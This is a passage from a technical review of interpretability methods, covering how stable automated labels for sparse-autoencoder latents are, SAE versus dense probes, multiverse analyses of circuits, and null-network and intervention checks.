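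Similar descriptions can get different scores. In all five draws, one Pythia latent received almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score stayed at 0.65, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the passages used for scoring caused the variation in simulation scores.

Random sampling alone probably doesn't explain the low values across draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent samples for more than 200 latents should give much closer averages. The five draws also rank in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia, so something about each draw seems to have shifted most latents' scores together. Each draw may have used the same random numbers for every latent, and so selected passages of the same rank.

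The ICC used for draws counts such a shift as variance within latents, which can make the estimate negative. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor.

Detection is too coarse to rank most latents reliably. Its average score hardly changed between draws, but the latents' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one changed answer moves a latent's score by 0.05.

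### Top-ranked latents

Researchers often use scores to choose which latents to study. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring latents under different conditions. For each pair of top-ten lists, they divided the intersection over union by the value expected for random choices, so a result of 1 means the lists overlap as much as they would by chance.

Across draws on Pythia, this ratio was 0.8 for simulation, 1.7 for purity and 2.1 for detection. Two top tens for detection typically shared fewer than one latent. A shift that affects all latents equally can't explain such a small overlap, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. The ratio for fuzzing was 6.2, which is clearly above chance, but the top tens shared only about two latents. Across paraphrases, however, the top tens for detection shared about nine.

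When the corpus changed, overlap fell close to chance mainly for simulation, at 0.7 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times on Apertus. For detection, overlap was 4.3 and 9.2 times chance. Van der Ben and colleagues caution that disagreement between corpora isn't necessarily an error, because a latent may really respond to only one kind of text.

They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. However, the overlap they quote for this pair, 0.68 on both models, is identical to the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia in their results table, so the evidence about this pair is less clear than the general result.

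### Comparing SAE designs

Researchers also use average scores to argue that one SAE design is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from each of the four pipeline choices. On Pythia, the design's share was at most 2 per cent, while for simulation scores the draw accounted for 50 per cent and the corpus for 38. On Apertus, the design's share was at most 3 per cent for every score except detection, where it was 15 per cent in the full results but 11 in the main text.

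The four pipeline choices together therefore outweighed the design in every case. But this compares the sum of four sources with one, and only three designs contributed to the estimate. For detection on Apertus, the design mattered more than the explainer (9 per cent) or the wording (13 per cent).

Even that result may partly reflect the pipeline. The BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70, and the other two had 0.62. But in the experiment on explainers, the same SAE averaged 0.62 with the same corpus and explainer.

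Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper using these scores report the following:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the overlap of top-ranked latents.

They also suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference, and treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice chance. The checklist doesn't include the scorer, which they kept fixed, but they cite earlier evidence that a smaller scorer lowers detection and fuzzing scores.

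### Labels across languages and scripts

A label can score well on the corpus that produced it and still fail elsewhere. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two standard alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so an analyst can change the script without changing the words. Native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases.

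Karne tested SAEs for Gemma 3 27B using their published labels from Neuronpedia, an online directory of latents. Each test pair consisted of a latent and a sentence. The latent had to be active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and its label had to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than a script or a particular word. If the label is right and the sentence contains the concept, the latent should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it was not.

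| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, latents failed to activate on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on the English paraphrase. The selection favours English and Russian, because every latent had to be active on a sentence in each. It doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the growing gap between Latin and Cyrillic is stronger evidence. The same latents were inactive on unrelated sentences 77 to 96 per cent of the time, which confirms that they respond to something specific.

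Karne suggests that latents work best on the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. The study also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent counted as a miss may have been active earlier in the sentence.

The label was often the problem. Karne inspected 60 misses and found that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences. In the other 42 per cent, the label fitted the latent's inactivity on the Serbian version but not its activity on the English and Russian versions. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners'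 demands. Karne did this check alone and could see which script each latent had missed.

The study's checks with other SAE settings cover a related result that doesn't depend on labels, the overlap between two sentences' active latents. The average intersection over union was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Changing only the script of a Serbian sentence gave 0.73, rewording an English sentence gave 0.63, and changing from Serbian to Russian in the same script gave 0.50. This order held with a dictionary 16 times as large and with SAEs that allow more active latents. It also held when Karne averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, but then the overlap no longer clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

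Karne didn't repeat the label test with these settings. The miss rates showed the same pattern with labels from a second language model, without the filter for content labels, and on two smaller Gemma models. The effect of a larger dictionary on the miss rates is unknown.

### Whether a latent responds to similar text

A latent may be inactive on passages that closely resemble its strongest examples, even when they are in the same language. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that texts similar to those that activate it will also activate it. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating passages and asked for ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent.

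Tian and colleagues deliberately left the label out of the request. If a latent doesn't respond to new examples of its label, the problem could be with either the latent or the label. In the toy network, new examples of "French" would include both statements and questions, so the latent for $(1,0)$ would respond to only half of them. If the writer instead saw the activating passages, noticed that they were all statements, and wrote more statements, the latent would respond to every new one. In early tests, adding automatic labels to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the latents. Tian and colleagues believe this was because some labels were too general.

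They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents that passed their filters, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Most of these also had high sensitivity, but 82 responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 to at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was 0.24, so a good label score is only weak evidence that a latent will respond to similar text.

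The low scores could mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared passages with a latent's activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79 per cent of the generated passages indistinguishable from the examples when those passages had failed to activate the latent, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it. The similarity of these rates supports the method, although people may miss a subtle property that the latent responds to.

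Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. The decline also appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. One possible cause is absorption, in which a general latent is inactive where a more specific one activates instead. The filters removed latents that were rarely active or that needed more context than the short passages provided. They excluded 51 per cent of latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger, so the averages cover only the simpler, more frequently active latents.

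### One description for several latents

Most scores test one latent at a time, so they don't show whether a latent's description also fits other latents. In the toy network's three-direction dictionary, the sentence is French whenever the latent for $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ is active. Both latents could be labelled "French" and score perfectly if the inactive examples are in other languages, even though the two are never active on the same input.

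In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, two Apertus latents received similar descriptions on some datasets and different ones on others. On the Pile, both descriptions were about titles, headings and introductory text, and on computer code, both were about assembly language. The descriptions differed on C4 and Wikipedia; on Wikipedia, for example, one was about attributing statements and the other about the passive voice. An analyst could test for such overlap by giving the scorer one description and passages from several latents, and asking which passages the description fits.

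### Describing inputs or effects

All the labels so far describe the inputs that activate a latent. A label can instead describe the latent's effect on the network's output. The J-lens readouts discussed earlier do this by listing the tokens that an activation makes more likely.

The two kinds of description can differ even when both are correct. The toy latent for $(1,0)$ is active only on French statements, so "French statement" describes its inputs. Its dictionary direction is also $(1,0)$, and adding this to an English question's activation, $(0,1)$, gives a French question's activation, $(1,1)$. The direction adds French without changing whether the sentence is a question. If the network's output depends only on $a$, "French" correctly describes the latent's effect, even though it gets a lower detection score than "French statement". If the output depends only on $b$, adding the direction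 doesn't change the output, but "French statement" still describes when the latent is active.

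## How the choices act together

The previous sections mostly describe the effects of changing one choice at a time. This can mislead an analyst because the choices may interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another.

### Interactions in the toy network

The table shows how many bits of information a probe gains from the toy network's activations. The quadratic probe receives $ab$ as well as $a$ and $b$.

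| Target | Inputs | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Gain from the quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ but not both | All four | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ or $b$ but not both | Only those with $a = b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | All four | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | Only those with $a = b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Where $a = b$, the exclusive-or is always false, so no probe has any uncertainty to reduce. The interaction between decoder class and dataset is the difference between the two gains, $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. For the target $a$, the interaction is zero because a linear probe already gains the full bit on either dataset. Whether decoder class and dataset interact therefore depends on the vocabulary.

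Suppose an analyst studies the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ with a linear probe, using only the inputs where $a = b$. Switching to a quadratic probe alone gains nothing, and neither does adding the missing inputs alone. Making both changes gains 1 bit, so testing them separately could lead her to conclude wrongly that neither choice matters. Van der Ben and colleagues varied their labelling choices one at a time, so their variance shares can't reveal such a combination.

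Decomposition and labelling can interact too. The next table gives the detection score of the label "French" for the latent with direction $(1,0)$.

| Dictionary | Inactive examples without $a$ | All inactive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 1 | 1 |
| Three directions | 1 | 0.83 |

An analyst who tests the label only on the easier examples would conclude that the larger dictionary hasn't changed the latent's meaning.

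### Do SAE latents make better classifiers?

Two 2025 papers reached different conclusions about whether SAE latents are better inputs for a classifier than the original activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues) reported that they are better in most tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues) found no consistent advantage over dense probes, which use the original activations. Both papers relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models, but the rest of their pipelines differed.

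| Choice | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly safety-related, such as detecting toxic text | 113 varied yes/no datasets |
| Tokens used by the SAE probe | All, by adding up each latent's values | The last one |
| Latents kept | All | The 16 or 128 whose averages differ most between classes |
| Latent values | 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 | Unchanged |
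| Dense baseline | Linear probe on the last token | Best of five methods on the last token |

Kantamneni and colleagues asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and then measured it on separate test examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't improve the average when training examples were few or one class was rare.

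SAE probes also often did worse than dense ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, identified English texts containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

A text has one activation per token, so an analyst who uses several tokens has to combine them, which is known as pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether pooling could explain the earlier positive results. They gave the SAE probe each latent's maximum over all tokens. They then gave the dense baseline a comparable option, an attention-pooled probe with the score

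$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}} .$$

Training sets both vectors. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines its contribution to the answer.

| SAE probe uses | Dense baseline uses | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
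| Either, chosen by validation | Last token or attention pooling, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

Pooling makes the SAE probe look much better when the dense probe uses only the last token, but more than half of that advantage disappears when both probes can use the whole text. The reported percentages rest on few datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60.

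Giving both probes the same pooling rule isn't necessarily fair either. In an earlier experiment, Bricken and other researchers took the maximum over tokens for both and found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling works poorly for dense probes, and they point out that individual entries of an activation are unlikely to have a special meaning.

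The result of binarisation, which turns each pooled value into 0 or 1, also depends on the pooling rule. Suppose a latent has the value 0.4 on each of three tokens and the threshold is 1. The sum is 1.2, which becomes 1, but the maximum is 0.4, which becomes 0. Gallifant and colleagues got good results by binarising sums when they kept all latents, but binarisation could hurt results when they first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they binarised maxima.

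Feature selection may change the effect of dictionary size. Gallifant and colleagues kept every latent, so a wider SAE gave their classifier more inputs, and scores fell as width increased. Kantamneni and colleagues selected a fixed number of latents and found that width hardly mattered. The two studies also used different tasks, so the comparison suggests an interaction but doesn't establish one.

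The positive result is less clear than its summary implies. Gallifant and colleagues list 12 direct comparisons between SAE features and dense probes for detecting toxicity in several languages. The SAE features scored higher in seven and the dense probes in four, with one tie. The largest difference in F1 was 0.014. When they tested transfer between languages, the full set of SAE features had the best peak score, but a small selection of latents had a better average.

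Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that pooling alone can't explain the disagreement, because both groups examined it. To attribute the difference to one choice, researchers would have to match the model, data, feature selection and classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues also don't compare an attention-pooled dense probe with the other group's exact method, which gives the classifier binarised sums of all latents.

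Neither study shows a consistent advantage for SAE latents over a carefully tuned dense probe with access to the same tokens. Gallifant and colleagues show that SAE features from a whole text can beat a dense probe on its last token, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the dictionary and how much from the extra tokens.

Dense probes also scored higher than SAEs on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests both on activations with known features. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for dense linear probes. But the probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, which may be easier to detect because they have more positive examples.

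A fairer test on language models would vary pooling and input type together. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes such a design. It combines linear and SAE probes with each of four pooling rules (mean, maximum, last token and a weighted sum), and also includes an attention probe.

### Multiverse analysis

Each group in this dispute could defend its choices, but neither ran its analysis with the other's. Multiverse analysis runs a grid of defensible pipelines instead of just one. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) traces the worry about unreported choices to Leamer in 1983, and the method's modern form to Steegen and others in 2016.

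Before seeing any results, the analyst lists every defensible option for each choice, such as "linear" and "quadratic" for the decoder class, and chooses the validity checks and a rule for turning each result into a conclusion. She then runs every combination and reports how often each conclusion occurs, along with the runs that failed. Four options for each of five choices give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, and running each with five seeds takes 5,120 runs.

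Fixing the grid in advance makes it harder to publish only the most convenient result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) shows how much room there can be for such selection. AI systems that independently analysed the same data often disagreed. The distribution of their results shifted when researchers changed the language model or the persona in its instructions, even among runs that an AI auditor had judged methodologically sound.

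The share of specifications that support a conclusion depends on which ones the analyst includes, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. In the toy network, one of the four specifications for the exclusive-or recovers it. If the analyst adds cubic probes, which do no better than quadratic ones here, the share rises to two in six, although she has learned nothing about the network. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that there is no single correct multiverse, and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects. *IPMAN* (2026) adds that critics can misuse a wide spread of results to attack a whole field if they ignore which choices produced the spread.

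Researchers often estimate the influence of each choice by fitting a regression to the results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the estimates may be wrong if the regression doesn't describe the grid well. A regression without an interaction term fails in this way on the exclusive-or. It gives the quadratic probe and the full dataset an effect of 0.5 bits each. It predicts 0.75 bits when both are present, 0.25 with only one and $-0.25$ with neither, but the correct values are 1, 0 and 0.

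### A multiverse of circuits

In the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied multiverse analysis to circuits. A circuit is a set of connections in a network that an analyst identifies as producing a particular behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary".

He took every level of every choice from published implementations and registered the plan before running the main experiment. The grid contained:

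- seven objectives for ranking connections
- seven ways of removing a connection, five of which also need one of four kinds of altered prompt
- four metrics for judging a circuit
- three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds.

The removal methods and altered prompts make $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations. One objective crashed every time, which left $6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$ specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so 7,561 were usable.

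A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give statement $c$.

The four exclusive-or specifications in the toy network give a small example. One leads to the conclusion "readable" and three to "not readable", so

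$$F = 1 - \frac{1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 2}{4 \cdot 3} = \frac12 .$$

Three of the six pairs disagree, although 75 per cent of the specifications give the same answer. Fixing the decoder class leaves two pairs. The linear pair agrees and the quadratic pair doesn't, so the flip rate is still one half. Fixing the dataset instead gives the same result. When choices interact, standardising one of them may not reduce disagreement.

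Mahale found a high flip rate even after standardising the most influential choice, the metric.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All usable specifications | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, random circuits | 42.3% |

The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of usable specifications, and the next most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale calls these contradictory, but they describe circuits of different sizes, and a few connections in late layers could belong to a much larger circuit that lies mostly in early ones. The lower flip rate at a fixed size suggests that size accounts for much of the disagreement, though statements about the layers alone still differ in 27.1 per cent of pairs with the same size.

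Mahale tested whether different circuits do the same job by comparing the examples each one got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their overall accuracies, so they don't appear to be equivalent versions of one mechanism. This fits earlier work he cites, which argues that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation.

Choices in the experiment also interacted. In a statistical breakdown, the combination of removal method and altered prompts accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the removal method alone accounted for 4.4 per cent. The metric accounted for 0.7 per cent, although holding it constant reduced disagreement between statements the most. Standardising the choices that most affect circuit size therefore wouldn't necessarily make the statements agree.

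The headline flip rate depends on which specifications produced usable results. One metric lost only 0.3 per cent of its specifications, while the others lost 63 to 78 per cent. That metric therefore supplies 52 per cent of the usable results instead of the planned 25, and a balanced set could have a different flip rate.

At equal size, the discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, which is evidence that they carry some information about the network. Pooling circuits of all sizes also reverses this comparison, with random circuits having a flip rate of 67.7 per cent against 73.2 per cent for the discovered ones. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches almost every component, so these circuits all receive the same statement.

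All these results come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it when he published the preprint.

### From circuits to features

A multiverse analysis of features could reuse much of this design. Researchers could take the options for each choice from published practice, register the grid, count failed runs and publish their rule for drawing conclusions from the results. They should also compare results at a fixed dictionary size and number of active latents, since differences in either could distort pooled figures, as differences in circuit size did.

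Comparing features is harder than comparing circuits. Every circuit in GPT-2 small is drawn from the same 32,491 connections, so their overlap is easy to count. Latents from different SAEs must first be matched to each other, and their measured overlap depends on the matching rule. Each new combination of training text, dictionary size and seed also requires training another SAE, so testing many combinations takes a lot of compute.

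Labels create another difficulty. Mahale kept language models out of his procedure so that their variability wouldn't mix with that of the circuits. But a multiverse of features has to include a language model in its grid, because automated labelling is one of the choices it should vary. Researchers would still need to fix in advance a rule for when two descriptions mean the same thing.

Some choices also change the question being asked. In the toy network, a quadratic probe can read the exclusive-or but a linear probe can't. Both results are true, so counting them as a flip would exaggerate the disagreement. The analyst should either include the decoder class in the conclusion or ask a question that doesn't depend on it, such as whether changing $b$ affects the output. When the target is the exclusive-or, the validity checks should also exclude the dataset where $a = b$, because the target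 is always 0 there and can't be used to test a probe.

No published study appears to have crossed all five choices, though some cross a few. For example, Delisle and Tan tested classifiers built on SAE latents across four text-classification tasks, two types of SAE, five seeds, three numbers of latents and two pooling rules. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose crossing dictionaries with methods for selecting latents and methods for using them to control a model, with dense probes for comparison. Neither design varies the labelling method.

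## Checks against untrained networks and by intervention

An analyst who can't run a full grid of specifications can still check a single pipeline in two ways. She can apply it to an untrained network and see whether it recovers features there too. She can also change a recovered feature while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

### The null-network test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

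*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the principal components still correlated with the reviews' sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A correction for the number of tests removes correlations like these. It doesn't help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. For such cases, the researchers propose a test against null networks. The analyst keeps the architecture, the inputs and every step of the pipeline, but replaces the trained weights with random ones. She does this $B$ times and compares the trained network's score $T$ with all the null scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$:

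$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1} .$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. If a researcher tests twelve layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve to correct for this, a layer's p-value must be at most about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null networks.

Suppose an untrained version of the toy network mixes the two attributes at random, so that $h = M(a,b)$ for a random two-by-two matrix $M$. Such a matrix is almost always invertible, so a linear probe can undo the mixing and recover $a$ perfectly. All 20 null scores then equal the trained network's score, and $\hat p = 21/21 = 1$. The layer contains the attribute "French", but the probe's success is not evidence that training put it there.

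An analyst can also randomise only part of the network, which tests a narrower claim.

| What the analyst randomises | What stays the same | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training made the property easier to read |
| All layers above the token embeddings | The trained vectors for input tokens | The layers add something to those vectors |
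| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That block contributes |
| The coordinates of the activation, by a rotation | All the information in the activation | The result depends on individual neurons |

The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to a layer of an image network was a test of the last kind.

Dead Salmons applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random null networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the null networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its lead over the null networks grew in later layers and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the null networks.

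The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the spread expected under the null. An analyst who compared the final layer only with guessing would credit it with geographical structure that is mostly already in the embeddings.

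### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the usual SAE pipeline on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was made the same way as the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

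The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each version of each model, had a language model label 100 latents per SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The result for the smallest models agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

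Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores are unreliable for single latents, which could hide some differences. But averages over 100 latents are steadier, and the control's low scores show that fuzzing can detect missing structure.

Random networks can score well because they inherit structure from their inputs. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

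$$Wx = (WD)z ,$$

which has the same sparse values $z$ along new directions. An SAE can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that random nonlinear layers can make data look sparser. When they passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs were almost as sparse for Gaussian noise as for inputs with real sparse structure. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

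The labels for a random network can therefore be correct. A latent that responds to the word "lion" is easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained. To tell such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. The result is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. The measure is only a rough guide to abstraction, because the noise control had high values too. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, only that a high average label score isn't enough to show that they do.

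### Dictionaries with random parts

Another check keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and compared them with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version has fixed random dictionary directions. The frozen-encoder version has fixed random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. The soft-frozen version starts with random dictionary directions and lets each one move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

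According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for label accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test replaces, for example, the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country to Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

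The match is much closer for the soft-frozen version than for the other two.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Each latent can therefore turn a long way towards a real feature and still count as close to random. The fully frozen versions are a stricter null, and they did clearly worse than trained SAEs on reconstruction and editing.

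The trained SAE and the SAEs with frozen components differed much less when classification used a single latent. At one sparsity level, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of the latents had label scores above 0.7, so an analyst who showed only her best examples could make even this dictionary look interpretable.

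Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. The SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

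### Editing an activation

Of these scores, only the editing score comes from an intervention and so tests whether the network uses a feature. Interventions take three common forms. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. Ablation sets a latent to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value on another input.

For example, an analyst can save a component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$ along a single direction $v$ of length one, she computes

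$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v .$$

An edit to an SAE latent needs extra care, because the SAE doesn't reconstruct the activation exactly. If the analyst changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$ and inserts the new reconstruction $Dz'$, she also removes the error $h - Dz$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error:

$$h' = Dz' + (h - Dz) = h + D(z' - z) .$$

Suppose the toy network's output equals $b$, and its SAE has one latent for each attribute. The sparsity penalty shrinks the latents' values from 1 to 0.9. For a French question, the reconstruction is $(0.9, 0.9)$ and the error is $(0.1, 0.1)$. If the analyst sets the "French" latent to zero and drops the error, the activation becomes $(0, 0.9)$. The output falls from 1 to 0.9, although French has no effect on it. If she keeps the error, the activation is $(0.1, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

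If the error is kept, the ablation fails to remove a tenth of the attribute $a$. The edited activation may also never occur naturally. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the edit with others of the same size, using replacement values that occur on real inputs and measuring effects on unrelated outputs.

### Activation statistics and the effect of an edit

Researchers often choose latents by their activation statistics, for example by picking those that are more active when the model gives a certain answer. They then edit those latents and expect the answer to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such statistics do not in general determine the effect of an edit.

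The toy corpus in which $a = b$ shows why. Suppose the output equals $a$ on every input. It then also equals

$$F_t(h) = a + t(a - b)$$

for every number $t$, because $a - b$ is always zero. Adding $(1,0)$ to the activation changes this output by $1 + t$, which could be any positive or negative number. The recorded activations and outputs are the same for every $t$, so no correlation, probe or significance test computed from them can tell which value is right.

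Guo and colleagues prove this for any edit whose average lies partly outside the space spanned by differences between observed activations. The proof assumes that the rest of the network could be any function from a broad class, which must allow added linear terms like $t(a-b)$. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed space. But they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activation differences can span only ten dimensions, so larger groups would leave less of the edit outside.

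An analyst with access to the weights can compute the missing information from the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. For an edit that adds $\Delta(h)$, Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb E\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right].$$

This is the average effect of the edit, assuming the edit is small enough that the output changes in proportion to it. TCAV uses the same kind of derivative for a single input.

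They compare it with the prediction of a linear probe. Let $s = w \cdot h$ be a latent's score, $\beta = \operatorname{cov}(s, F)/\operatorname{Var}(s)$ the slope of the output on that score, and $\bar u$ the average edit. The probe-implied change is

$$\rho(\Delta) = \beta\,(w \cdot \bar u).$$

To split the gap between the two, let $\gamma$ be the average gradient and let

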